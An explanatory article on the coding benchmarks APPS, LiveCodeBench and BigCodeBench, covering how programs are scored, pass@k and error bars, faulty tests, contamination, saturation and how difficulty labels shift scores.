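# APPS, LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench as measures of coding ability: contamination, difficulty and library use

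## How a coding benchmark turns programs into a score

APPS, LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench measure the programming ability of large language models using collections of problems with tests attached. A model reads a problem and writes a program, a scoring script runs the program on the tests, and the score is the share of problems whose program passes. APPS, from 2021, is a fixed set of contest and interview problems. LiveCodeBench, from 2024, includes the release date of every contest problem, so users can select those that appeared after a model's training. BigCodeBench, also from 2024, consists of tasks whose solutions combine functions from many Python libraries.

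The usual points of comparison are two smaller benchmarks from 2021, HumanEval and MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems). In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) released HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. MBPP is a set of simple tasks for basic coding skill. In *LiveCodeBench*, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) judged both benchmarks "no longer sufficient" for assessing new models.

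These benchmarks run the programs because two correct programs can look nothing alike, so comparing their text with a reference solution works badly. In *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) tried BLEU, a standard measure of word overlap with a reference text, on the output of the model GPT-Neo. BLEU rose from 27.1 on introductory problems to 29.3 on competition problems, while the share of problems the model solved fell from 3.9% to zero.

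### From prompt to verdict

In one APPS problem, Mahmoud and Ehab start with a whole number n between 1 and a billion and take turns subtracting from it, with Mahmoud going first. Mahmoud may subtract only even numbers and Ehab only odd ones. Each number subtracted must be at least 1 and no more than what is left. Whoever cannot move loses. The task is to determine who wins for a given n if both play optimally.

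The winner depends only on whether n is even or odd. If n is even, Mahmoud subtracts all of it and Ehab cannot move. If n is odd, any move Mahmoud makes leaves an odd number, which Ehab then subtracts in full. If n is 1, Mahmoud cannot move.

The prompt contains the problem text, a line telling the model which format to use, and a cue for the answer. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, produced this program:

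```
n = int(input())
if n % 2 == 0:
    print('Mahmoud')
else:
    print('Ehab')
```

Each test pairs an input with the expected output. The model is given only the few tests that appear as examples in the problem text. For a test with input 7, the scoring script starts the program, feeds it "7" and compares what it prints with the expected output, "Ehab". Then it does the same for the next test. A program can fail a test by printing the wrong output, crashing, running too long, or not starting because of a syntax error. If it fails any test, it does not count as solving the problem.

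The program above uses the standard-input format, so it reads text and prints text. In the function format, the prompt also includes a header for the model to complete. For the same game, the header might be `def winner(n: int) -> str:`, and a test would call `winner(7)` and check that the function returns "Ehab". A function that printed the name instead of returning it would fail, even if its logic were right. HumanEval uses only the function format. APPS and LiveCodeBench use both. In LiveCodeBench, problems from the site LeetCode come with a function header, and those from AtCoder and Codeforces use standard input. For function problems in APPS, the model has to copy the header into its answer, or the answer does not count.

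Passing every test is a hard standard. On introductory APPS problems, GPT-Neo passed 14.7% of the tests on average but passed every test on only 3.9% of the problems. Hendrycks and colleagues called the second figure "strict accuracy", and later work reports it rather than the average.

Whether a program passes also depends on the software versions, time limits and scoring code used to test it. Chen and colleagues ran programs from their model Codex with a three-second limit in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where faulty or malicious code can do no damage. Codex solved 3.7% of interview-level APPS problems when given 1,000 tries at each. The figure was 7.9% when the researchers also counted programs that timed out on some tests but gave no wrong answer. The stricter figure is the proper one because contests reject slow programs, but a different time limit or a faster computer would have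 changed it.

### pass@1 and pass@k

Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can yield a working program on one try and a broken one on the next. The standard score, pass@1, is the share of problems a model solves when it generates one program for each. To reduce the effect of chance, evaluators often generate n programs per problem. If c of them pass, the problem's score is c/n, and pass@1 is the average of these scores across all problems. LiveCodeBench uses ten programs per problem.

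The related score pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k programs passes. Simply generating k programs and looking gives a noisy answer, so Chen and colleagues generate a larger number n, count the c that pass, and compute for each problem

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that k programs drawn from the n all come from the failures. Suppose 3 of 10 programs pass and k is 5. There are 252 ways to choose five programs from ten and 21 ways to choose five from the seven failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. A tempting shortcut is to take the 30% success rate and compute 1 − 0.7^5, which gives 83%. The shortcut is biased: on average it comes out too low.

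The gap between pass@1 and pass@k can be large. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one program per problem and 72.3% with a hundred. But pass@100 measures what a model can achieve when someone already has the tests and can pick out a program that passes, and a user asking for one program doesn't have that help. Comparing pass@1 with pass@k also shows how consistent a model is. If a model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, its pass@1 and pass@5 are both 50%. If it instead solves every problem half the time, its pass@1 is still 50%, but its pass@5 is 97%.

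### How much of a score is luck

A benchmark contains some problems and not others, and a different selection would have given a different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the problems as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool. The standard error of a score p on n problems, with one program per problem, is then

SE = sqrt(p(1−p)/n),

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. Three sizes matter for the benchmarks here: 148 problems (BigCodeBench-Hard, a harder subset of BigCodeBench), 175 (a narrow time window of LiveCodeBench) and 1,140 (the whole of BigCodeBench).

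| Problems | Standard error at 50% | 95% interval at 50% | Standard error at 90% | 95% interval at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 4.1 points | ±8.1 | 2.5 points | ±4.8 |
| 175 | 3.8 points | ±7.4 | 2.3 points | ±4.4 |
| 1,140 | 1.5 points | ±2.9 | 0.9 points | ±1.7 |

Comparing two models takes more care because both scores are uncertain. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates how large a gap must be to be significant at the usual 5% level on HumanEval, which has 164 problems and is therefore similar in size to the two small sets. If two models score around 50% and only their total scores are known, the gap must be about 11 points. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, since similar models tend to fail the same problems. Also averaging over many programs per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

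Averaging over several programs per problem reduces the effect of chance variation between attempts, but not the effect of which problems are in the set. In an example of Miller's, where problem difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, averaging ten programs per problem cuts the variance by 60%, and no number of programs can cut it by more than two thirds. Scores averaged this way therefore vary somewhat less than the table suggests.

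The formula also relies on a bell-curve approximation, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using it with fewer than a few hundred questions. For example, a model that solves 146 of 148 problems scores 98.6%, but the formula puts the upper end of its interval at 100.5%, above the maximum possible score. The approximation is less inaccurate for scores near the middle of the scale.

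The problems in these benchmarks are not a random sample of all programming, so the error bars show only how much a score might shift by chance with other problems of the same kind. They do not account for tests that give the wrong verdict.

### When the tests are wrong

A false positive is a wrong program that passes all the tests. For the game above, a program that always prints "Ehab" would be a false positive if every test used an odd n. A false negative is a program that meets the task description but fails a test. Chen and colleagues found false negatives while building training problems. Some descriptions left part of the function's behavior unspecified, so a valid solution could fail because it handled that part differently from the test writer.

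Call p the true solve rate, the share of problems for which the model's program really is correct. Let g be the false-negative rate, the share of correct programs that the tests reject, and f the false-positive rate, the share of wrong programs that they accept. Correct programs that pass make up p(1−g) of the total, and wrong programs that pass make up (1−p)f. The measured score m is their sum:

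m = p(1−g) + (1−p)f.

If a weak model writes correct programs 2% of the time (p = 2%), and the tests pass 3% of wrong programs (f = 3%) and fail no correct ones (g = 0), the correct programs add 2 points to the score. The wrong ones add 98% × 3%, or 2.9 points. The score is 4.9%, more than double the true rate, and about 60% of the programs that pass are wrong.

Now suppose a strong model has p = 90%, f = 3% and g = 10%. Correct programs contribute 81 points and wrong ones only 0.3, for a score of about 81%. False positives add little because few of the programs are wrong. But the score is about 9 points too low, and nearly half of the recorded failures are correct programs. Even a perfect model would score only 90% on these tests. The main source of distortion therefore shifts from false positives to false negatives as models get stronger.

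*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same relation for grading by a language model. The score is too high when p is below f/(f+g) and too low when p is above it. With f = 3% and g = 10%, the crossing point is 23%. Anyone who knows f and g can also solve for p, using p = (m−f)/(1−f−g), a correction that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits to Rogan and Gladen in 1978. For coding benchmarks, f and g are hard to measure because doing so requires checking programs by hand or against much better tests.

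Hendrycks and colleagues did a small check of this kind on the 890 APPS problems that have only two tests. GPT-Neo passed 12 of them, but when the researchers read the 12 programs, they found that 8 were wrong. They reported a false-positive rate of 8/886, just under 1%, and concluded that the noise was small. That rate is correct, but it is falsely reassuring for a model this weak, because two thirds of its passes on those problems were spurious.

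The share of passes that are wrong is different from f. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) took programs that had passed the original HumanEval and MBPP tests and ran them on much larger test suites. Weaker models' passes were wrong more often. The formula partly predicts this even if f is the same for every model, because weak models submit more wrong programs. The effect came largely from a subset of problems with poor tests, so using a single f for a whole benchmark is a simplification. False positives also build up in pass@k, because each extra program is another chance for a wrong one to pass.

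### Contamination, training cutoff and saturation

Even perfect tests cannot show how a model arrived at its program. Contamination is the presence of benchmark problems, their solutions or close copies in a model's training data. A contaminated model may be reproducing an answer from that data when the benchmark's users think it is solving the problem.

A training corpus can contain a benchmark problem in reworded form. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) distinguish exact duplicates, which contain the benchmark problem verbatim apart from formatting, from semantic duplicates, which share its algorithmic core in different words, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. For example, one MBPP problem is to flatten a list of lists into a single list. The researchers found a function in a training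 corpus that does this with different variable names and a different method, so a search for matching text would miss it.

LiveCodeBench scores a model on problems released after the model's training cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. If the developer has not published a cutoff, LiveCodeBench uses the model's release date instead. This guards against exact copies of the new problems appearing in the training data, but an older problem with the same core idea may still have been there.

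A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, require the top scores to be both statistically alike and near the highest level the benchmark appears to allow. If the scores are alike but not near that level, they call it stagnation. For example, five models stuck at 30% have stagnated, but a better model could still score higher. The ceiling may be below 100%, as with the tests above that reject a tenth of correct programs.

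A study of 60 benchmarks found high or very high saturation in 29 of them, but that count depends on how its saturation index estimates noise. The index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the gap expected from noise. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, it calculates the noise as if each benchmark had only the square root of its actual number of questions. For a benchmark of 148 problems where the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 88%, the index, which runs from 0 to 1, is about 0.9. Using all 148 problems in the noise calculation would give 0.27, which falls in the study's "low" band. In the study's own check, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same band when the index used the full number of questions, though the ranking of benchmarks stayed mostly the same.

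### Three meanings of "tool use"

In BigCodeBench, tool use means that the model writes one program that calls functions from existing libraries, rather than operating tools itself. For example, the program might read a table and draw a chart from it.

Elsewhere the phrase usually refers to a model that calls external tools while it works on an answer. The model sends a request, other software carries it out, and the model continues with the result. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* includes a toy version in which the model has 26 tools, one for each letter of the alphabet, and spells out strings by calling them in order.

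Some benchmarks test agents that work in a repository, the full set of files of a software project. In SWE-bench, which is built from real problem reports on the code-hosting site GitHub, agents read the existing code, edit it and run it over many steps. For the standard code-generation scores of APPS, LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench, the model doesn't work in a repository, and it submits its program without having run it.

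## What APPS, LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench contain

APPS and LiveCodeBench reuse problems that programming websites published for people to solve, while annotators wrote the tasks in BigCodeBench. A contest problem has a date and usually one right answer for each input, and thousands of contestants have already tried it. A task about software libraries starts without these advantages, but it is closer to what many programmers do at work.

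### APPS: problems from seven websites

APPS, the Automated Programming Progress Standard, contains 10,000 problems that Hendrycks and colleagues collected from AtCoder, CodeChef, Codeforces, Codewars, HackerRank, Kattis and LeetCode. They wrote a separate parser for each source, converted formulas to text, and dropped problems that depended on a picture. They removed duplicates by comparing the problems' wording, and student authors spent six months cleaning up the result. The problems average 293 words, and the collection includes 232,421 solutions by human programmers.

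Half of the APPS problems form a training set and half a test set, and APPS scores come from the test set. The test set has 1,000 introductory, 3,000 interview-level and 1,000 competition-level problems, so an overall score depends mostly on the interview problems. Of the 131,777 tests in APPS, about 106,000 belong to the test set, an average of 21.2 per problem, which leaves only about five per problem for the training set. Developers who use the training problems to check a model's programs during training therefore have much weaker tests than those used for the published scores.

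The websites judge programs differently, so Hendrycks and colleagues wrote one scoring script that combines the methods of several sites. It handles both the function format, which they call "call-based", and the standard-input format. Programs may import common Python modules.

The researchers proposed two scores. Let P be the number of problems and C_p the number of tests for problem p. Let x(p,c) be 1 if the program for problem p passes test c, and 0 if it fails. Then

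test case average = (1/P) Σ_p [ (1/C_p) Σ_c x(p,c) ]

strict accuracy = (1/P) Σ_p [ Π_c x(p,c) ]

The product in the second formula is 1 only if the program passes every test. Suppose a model attempts two problems, passing 19 of 20 tests on the first and both tests on the second. Its test case average is (95% + 100%)/2, or 97.5%, and its strict accuracy is 50%. Both scores weight every problem equally, however many tests it has.

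Hendrycks and colleagues included the test case average because models in 2021 solved so few problems that strict accuracy could have hidden their progress. They expected that later work might drop it, and their own results are a good reason to do so. The larger of their two GPT-2 models solved 1.3% of introductory problems and only 0.7% of interview problems, but it passed 7.4% of the tests on introductory problems and 9.1% on interview problems, so the average makes the harder problems look easier. A likely reason is that some problems have only two possible outputs, such as "YES" and "NO", and a wrong program can pass many of their tests by luck.

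The first strict-accuracy scores were these:

| Model | Parameters | Introductory | Interview | Competition | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (small) | 0.1 billion | 1.00% | 0.33% | 0% | 0.40% |
| GPT-2 (large) | 1.5 billion | 1.30% | 0.70% | 0% | 0.68% |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 3.90% | 0.57% | 0% | 1.12% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.20% | 0.03% | 0% | 0.06% |

GPT-Neo fully solved 56 of the 5,000 problems and GPT-3 solved three. But the researchers trained GPT-Neo and the GPT-2 models on the APPS training set, while GPT-3 had only two worked examples in its prompt. About 59% of GPT-3's programs for introductory problems had syntax errors, compared with about 3% of GPT-Neo's, and some of the faulty programs would have worked with the right formatting. GPT-3's low score therefore reflects trouble writing valid Python as well as trouble solving problems.

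### LiveCodeBench: contest problems with dates

Jain and colleagues took LiveCodeBench's problems from three of the sites that APPS used, but only from contests held since spring 2023. The version in their 2024 paper has 511 problems from May 2023 to May 2024. AtCoder supplied 267 of them and LeetCode 235. Codeforces supplied only nine, because its problems were harder and the site does not publish its longer tests in full. The researchers also left out problems above a certain difficulty rating.

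LiveCodeBench includes each problem's text, tests, contest date and, where available, a correct solution. A copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, includes a Codeforces problem called "Short Sort", dated 21 August 2023 and labelled "easy". Three cards with the letters a, b and c lie in a row in some order, and the task is to determine whether they can be put in the order "abc" with at most one swap of two cards.

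Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, prints the full prompt for this problem. The prompt opens with a statement that the model is an expert Python programmer, followed by the problem, the rules for input and output, a sample input with its expected output, and an instruction to read from standard input and put the code between markers. A correct program can count the positions at which the row differs from "abc" and print "YES" if there are none or two and "NO" if there are three. The sample covers all six possible orders, so a program that stored those six answers would pass.

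Jain and colleagues excluded problems with several correct answers from LiveCodeBench, because their scoring script would reject any valid answer other than the expected one. Hendrycks and colleagues describe no such filter for APPS. The exclusion makes the scoring more reliable but removes a common type of contest problem, in which the program must construct any one object with a given property, such as an arrangement of the numbers from 1 to n in which no two neighbors differ by 1. Jain and colleagues also excluded problems that depend on images and problems that ask the programmer to build a data structure.

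LiveCodeBench scores solutions with a modified version of the APPS checker that handles more edge cases, according to SourcePulse's *LiveCodeBench by LiveCodeBench*, a summary of the code repository. Other evaluation tools can run the same problems under their own settings. For example, EvalScope's *live code bench* gives a default limit of six seconds per test.

LiveCodeBench's first results use only problems from September 2023 onward. Meta's Llama 3 70B had a pass@1 of 28.3%, and DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter coding model had 23.6%. GPT-4 Turbo scored just under 40%, 16.2 points above the DeepSeek model. Scores have risen a great deal since then. A score of 69.9% ranks 92nd in a table by the model-testing company Vals AI, which now lists LiveCodeBench as an archived benchmark.

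### Growth up to version 6

LiveCodeBench's maintainers have added problems in numbered releases. Version 6 contains 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025, about twice the 511 in the original paper. By Klassert's count, 33% of the problems in version 6 are labelled "hard", compared with 24% of the original set. Two LiveCodeBench scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same release and the same time window.

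LiveCodeBench does not appear to have a version 7. The official repository still listed version 6 as the latest public release on 10 July 2026, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, and EvalScope's "release_latest" setting loads 1,055 problems, the same number as version 6. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) is a separate benchmark that uses problems from Codeforces and from two programming competitions, the ICPC and the IOI. Medalists from such contests label the problems and analyze the models' failures.

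The lack of new releases undermines the main purpose of LiveCodeBench. If a model's training data runs past April 2025, the public set has no problems from after its training cutoff, so LiveCodeBench becomes a fixed set like APPS. Klassert used all 1,055 problems and acknowledged that contamination might have affected the results, since the models came out after the newest problems. Jain and colleagues had expected the number of usable problems to shrink for newer models. They proposed adding more contest sites and writing a private set that they would never release.

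### LiveCodeBench's four tasks

A LiveCodeBench score usually refers to code generation, the task described so far. The 2024 paper includes three other tasks based on the same contests.

In self-repair, a model whose first program fails receives the problem, the failed program, and either the error message or a test that the program failed. It then writes a corrected version. The score is the share of problems solved on the first or second attempt.

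The self-repair score includes every problem solved on the first attempt, so a model that is good at generation gets a high score even if it never repairs anything. On medium problems, GPT-4 Turbo improved from 24.5% to 36.9% with the second attempt, which means that it fixed about 16% of its failures. Google's Gemini Pro went from 8.5% to 9.4% and fixed about 1%. The gap between the two models is therefore proportionally much wider in repair than in first attempts. Jain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between generation and self-repair scores across models, partly because both scores count the problems solved on the first attempt.

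Code execution tests whether a model can follow a program. The model gets a short Python function and an input, and has to work out what the function returns without running it. The researchers collected about 2,000 correct LeetCode solutions by human programmers and removed those with many nested loops, complicated arithmetic or very long runs. They ended up with 479 items from 85 problems, or between five and six per problem on average. The items carry less information than 479 unrelated questions would, because a model that misunderstands one item may well miss the others from the same problem.

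In test output prediction, the model gets the problem text and an input, but no program, and has to predict the output. For the card problem, a question might give the row "bca", and the right answer would be "NO". There are 442 of these questions, from 181 LeetCode problems. The task resembles writing a test by hand before the code exists, when a programmer has to know the right output without running anything.

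Models that did well on one task generally did well on the others, with correlations of at least 0.88 between every pair of tasks. But the order of the leading models sometimes changed between tasks. Claude 3 Opus trailed GPT-4 Turbo in code generation but beat it in test output prediction. The researchers tested more than code generation because of such exceptions. However, a model's generation score already provides most of the information about its rank that the three extra tasks give.

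### BigCodeBench: functions from many libraries

Most practical Python programs rely on several libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions. BigCodeBench has 1,140 tasks. They cover 723 function calls from 139 libraries in seven domains, according to *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (Xue, Uddin and Wang, 2025). *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (Menet, Hersche and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 2.8 libraries per task.

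According to *An evaluation of LLM code generation capabilities through graded exercises* (2024), human annotators built the BigCodeBench tasks from examples in ODEX, an earlier benchmark of short coding requests. They worked back and forth with GPT-4 to develop these examples into longer tasks.

Klassert reproduces the share of tasks that use at least one library from each domain:

| Domain | Share of tasks | Examples of libraries |
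|---|---|---|
| Computation | 63% | pandas, numpy, scipy |
| General | 44% | random, re, itertools |
| Visualization | 31% | matplotlib, seaborn |
| System | 30% | os, json, shutil |
| Time | 10% | datetime, pytz |
| Network | 8% | requests, socket |
| Cryptography | 5% | hashlib, base64 |

The shares add up to 191%, so the average task draws on about two domains. Because the shares are uneven, an overall score depends mainly on computation and very little on networking or cryptography. Menet and colleagues call the 139 libraries "external", but many of them, including random, os and json, come with Python. These probably appear far more often in a model's training data than a specialized package such as folium, which draws maps.

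Every task has a description, a reference solution and a set of unit tests, which call the function and check its behavior. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui, 2025) reports an average of 5.6 tests per task and about 99% branch coverage, meaning that the tests together run nearly all the paths a program can take at decision points such as an `if`. A test can still run a faulty line without detecting the error, because the tests don't necessarily check every result along the way.

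### The Complete and Instruct prompts

Each BigCodeBench task has two versions of its prompt. In the Complete version, the model continues a Python function that begins with a docstring, which is documentation written inside the code. The docstring describes the task and the input types, and gives notes and usage examples. The Instruct version is a shorter request in ordinary language, closer to what a person might type into a chatbot, but it still includes the import lines and the function header.

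The best model in the first evaluation solved about 60% of the tasks with the Complete prompt and 50% with the Instruct prompt, while humans reached 97%. Across all the models in that evaluation, scores were 8.5% lower on average with Instruct. According to Klassert, the benchmark's creators attribute the difference to details that the shorter prompt omits, such as parameter definitions, error-handling instructions and examples.

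Klassert's own experiment supports this explanation. It used a "fusion" prompt that adds the Complete version's requirements and examples to the Instruct text. All four models wrote more correct programs with this prompt, in every domain. But the prompt also used a layout taken from LiveCodeBench, so the added details may not account for the whole gain.

The Instruct score therefore combines two abilities, writing the code and guessing what the requester left unsaid. It may be useful for judging how well a model handles casual requests, but the Complete score is a cleaner measure of library knowledge. A BigCodeBench score means little unless the report says whether the prompt was Complete or Instruct.

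### The Hard subset

BigCodeBench-Hard consists of 148 tasks, or 13% of the total. According to Xue and colleagues, a task is included if it needs more than two libraries, its solution is longer than the average of 426 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and the models first evaluated solved it in fewer than half of their attempts. The last condition makes the subset depend on the models of 2024 and also favors tasks with faulty tests, since those have low success rates too.

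The subset has 854 tests, or 5.8 per task, which is barely more than the other tasks have. Ben Sghaier and colleagues gave the Instruct prompts to five fairly small models, including GPT-5 nano and Microsoft's Phi-4. The five models had pass@1 scores between 15.5% and 24.4%. Menet and colleagues tested three larger open-weight models from 2025 with their own prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 27%, MiniMax-M2.1 34% and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B 37%. The two sets of results are not strictly comparable because the prompts differ.

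### One task, step by step

One of the simpler BigCodeBench tasks, which Klassert prints in full, uses only two modules, itertools and random. The function receives a list of numbers and goes through all the orders in which they can appear. It shuffles each of these orders, adds up the absolute differences between neighboring numbers, and returns the average of the sums. The prompt supplies the two import lines and the function header. A correct answer could look like this:

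```
import itertools
from random import shuffle

def task_func(numbers=list(range(1, 3))):
    total = 0
    count = 0
    for order in itertools.permutations(numbers):
        order = list(order)
        shuffle(order)
        total += sum(abs(a - b) for a, b in zip(order, order[1:]))
        count += 1
    return total / count
```

The arithmetic is easy, but passing the result of one library function to the next is harder. `itertools.permutations` produces each order as a tuple, a type of sequence that Python does not allow a program to change. `shuffle` changes the sequence it receives, so it crashes when it gets a tuple of two or more numbers. The line `order = list(order)` prevents this by making a list, which the program can change. `shuffle` also returns nothing, so a programmer who writes `order = shuffle(order)`, which looks natural, loses the list and gets an error on the next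 line. To avoid both mistakes, the model has to know from its training what each function accepts and returns, because neither prompt includes documentation for the libraries.

Tasks that use more libraries have more points where one library's output becomes another's input. Suppose a function has to read a table with pandas, calculate averages with numpy and draw a bar chart with matplotlib. Writing it correctly requires knowing that `pandas.read_csv` returns a table object with named columns, that a column of numbers may be read as text, and that `matplotlib.pyplot.subplots` returns a figure and a set of axes, of which only the axes have a method for drawing bars. If the tests check for a title on the axes, a function that returns the figure will fail even though the chart looks right.

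The shuffling task's description gives the default input as the numbers from 1 to 10, but the header sets it to `range(1, 3)`, which contains only 1 and 2. If a model changed the header to match the description, the default call would go through 3,628,800 orderings instead of two, and the call might run out of time.

The result is also random. For the list 1, 2, 3, the differences add up to 2 or 3 depending on the order, so the average can fall anywhere between those values, and a test can't check for one exact number unless it controls the shuffling. Shuffling also makes the first step nearly pointless, because a shuffled order is random whatever the starting order. The task makes sense as an exercise in combining two functions, but a real user would be unlikely to ask for it.

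### The three side by side

| | APPS | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Seven programming websites | Contests on LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces | Annotators working with GPT-4, starting from ODEX |
| Size | 10,000 problems, 5,000 of them for testing | 511 problems in 2024, 1,055 in version 6 | 1,140 tasks, 148 of them in Hard |
| Prompt | Problem text, sometimes with a function header | Problem text with sample inputs and outputs, sometimes with a function header | Header with full documentation (Complete) or short request with header (Instruct) |
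| Average tests per task | 21.2 | About 17 | 5.6 |
| Release date for each task | No | Yes, May 2023 to April 2025 | No |
| What a pass requires | Expected output on every test | Expected output on every test | Function passes every unit test |

Test counts do not show which benchmark is strictest, because an APPS or LiveCodeBench test is one input with one expected output, while a single BigCodeBench unit test can call a function several times and check several properties of the result.

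APPS and LiveCodeBench barely test a model's knowledge of libraries because their problems are self-contained and can be solved with the basic features of Python. The problems also specify the task in far more detail than most requests at work, down to the layout of the output. LiveCodeBench covers a narrower range of contest problems than APPS because it leaves out the most difficult ones and those with several valid answers. Jain and colleagues recommend it only as a starting point, to be followed by tests from the field where the model will be used.

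BigCodeBench tasks require little algorithmic invention. Even the Hard subset selects for long solutions and many libraries rather than for difficult ideas. The import lines in the prompt name the libraries to use, so a high score does not show that the model can choose well among several packages. The model also has to work without documentation, which a programmer would normally consult.

All three benchmarks are limited to Python, so *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) extended LiveCodeBench to other programming languages. None of the three measures whether other people could read or maintain the code, because the score depends only on the tests. The shuffling function above would still pass if every variable had a meaningless one-letter name.

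## How problem difficulty is chosen and what it does to scores

Contest sites grade their problems by difficulty, and APPS and LiveCodeBench use those grades to sort problems into three levels. LiveCodeBench also uses them to exclude the hardest problems. These choices alone can shift a model's score by several points.

### How the problems get their labels

APPS takes its problems from several websites, each with its own difficulty scale, and Hendrycks and colleagues merged the scales into three levels. On Kattis, for example, problems rated below 3 became "introductory", those from 3 to 5 "interview" and those above 5 "competition". Most programmers with a year or two of experience should be able to solve an introductory problem, such as counting the vowels in a string. Interview problems may need trees, graphs or a nontrivial algorithm. Competition problems are at the level of the most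 advanced school and college contests.

APPS has 3,639 introductory, 5,000 interview and 1,361 competition problems. Competition problems were scarce, so the researchers put 1,000 of them in the test set and kept 361 for training. To reach 1,000, they accepted problems with only two tests, mostly from Kattis, so some of the problems labeled hardest have the weakest tests.

Jain and colleagues limited the difficulty of LiveCodeBench much more tightly. From AtCoder they took only the beginner contests, and they dropped any problem worth more than 500 points. From Codeforces they used only Divisions 3 and 4, the rounds for lower-rated contestants, and problems rated up to 1300. LeetCode problems kept the site's own labels. *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the separate benchmark that medalists label, also uses Codeforces ratings but sets its levels far higher:

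| Benchmark and source | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS, Kattis | Below 3 | 3 to 5 | Above 5 |
| LiveCodeBench, AtCoder | Under 200 points | 200 to under 400 | 400 to 500 |
| LiveCodeBench, Codeforces | 800 | Above 800, up to 1000 | Above 1000, up to 1300 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Up to 2000 | Above 2000, up to 3000 | Above 3000 |

Every Codeforces problem in LiveCodeBench, including the "hard" ones, would therefore count as easy in LiveCodeBench Pro. The AtCoder problems are also far easier than those in a contest final. According to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026), the five problems in that final were worth 900 to 2,500 points each.

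The labels also differ between LiveCodeBench's sources. AtCoder supplied 77 of the 123 hard problems in the 2024 version, while LeetCode supplied 113 of the 206 medium ones. So a gap between a model's medium and hard scores may partly come from the change of website and the switch between writing a function and reading standard input.

### Why very hard and very easy problems reveal little

Jain and colleagues left the hardest problems out of LiveCodeBench because models in 2024 would have failed nearly all of them. OpenAI had reported a Codeforces rating of 392 for GPT-4, which put it in the bottom 5% of participants. If every model scores close to zero, the scores can't be used to tell which is better.

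The Codeforces rating system makes this argument precise. Problems and contestants share one scale, and a contestant has a 50% chance of solving a problem with the same rating. For a contestant rated r and a problem rated d, *LiveCodeBench Pro* gives the chance as

chance of solving = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − r)/400)).

Suppose two models have ratings of 392 and 592. On problems rated 800, the formula predicts that they solve 9% and 23%, so a hundred problems would usually be enough to tell them apart. On problems rated 2000, it predicts 0.01% and 0.03%, so both would almost certainly score zero.

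Easy problems also fail to separate strong models. Two models rated 2600 and 2800 should both solve more than 99.9% of problems rated 1300, but on problems rated 2700, the weaker one should solve 36% and the stronger one 64%. LiveCodeBench's difficulty limits were therefore sensible for the models of 2024, but they made it likely that stronger models would saturate the benchmark.

### How the mix of levels changes a score

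An overall score is an average, so it depends on how many problems come from each level. Suppose model A solves 90% of easy problems, 40% of medium ones and 5% of hard ones. The 2024 version of LiveCodeBench has 182 easy, 206 medium and 123 hard problems, which gives

(182 × 90% + 206 × 40% + 123 × 5%) / 511 = 49.4%.

A would score 45% if each level had the same number of problems, and 43% if the levels had the same proportions as in the APPS test set.

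The mix can also decide which of two models comes out ahead. Model B solves 80% of easy problems, 45% of medium ones and 10% of hard ones:

| Mix of easy, medium and hard | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench 2024 (36%, 40%, 24%) | 49.4% | 49.0% |
| Equal thirds | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| APPS test set (20%, 60%, 20%) | 43.0% | 45.0% |

This example isolates the effect of the proportions. A real model's three success rates would differ between benchmarks, because an APPS interview problem and a LiveCodeBench medium problem may not be equally hard.

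The mix of difficulties also changed between releases of LiveCodeBench. About a third of the problems in version 6 are hard, a larger share than before. If the rest kept the old ratio of easy to medium, model A would score about 44%, five points lower than before. The choice of time window mattered much less in the original paper. A would score 49.1% on the 349 problems from September 2023 onward, which Jain and colleagues used for their main results.

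Averaging across difficulty levels also hides differences between models. If two models solve every easy problem and no hard ones, a 20-point gap on medium problems shrinks to 8 points in the overall score on the 2024 version. Jain and colleagues reported results for each level separately partly for this reason. Scores by level are also easier to compare across releases, although the problems within a level may change too.

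### LiveCodeBench near its ceiling

By September 2026, LiveCodeBench no longer separated the leading models well. In Vals AI's final table, dated 1 September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led with 90.52%, and another 70 of the 143 entries scored between 80% and 90%. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because of saturation.

The top five models scored between 88.65% and 90.52%. Version 6 has about 1,055 problems. With that many, the 1.9-point gap between first and fifth is only 1.4 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

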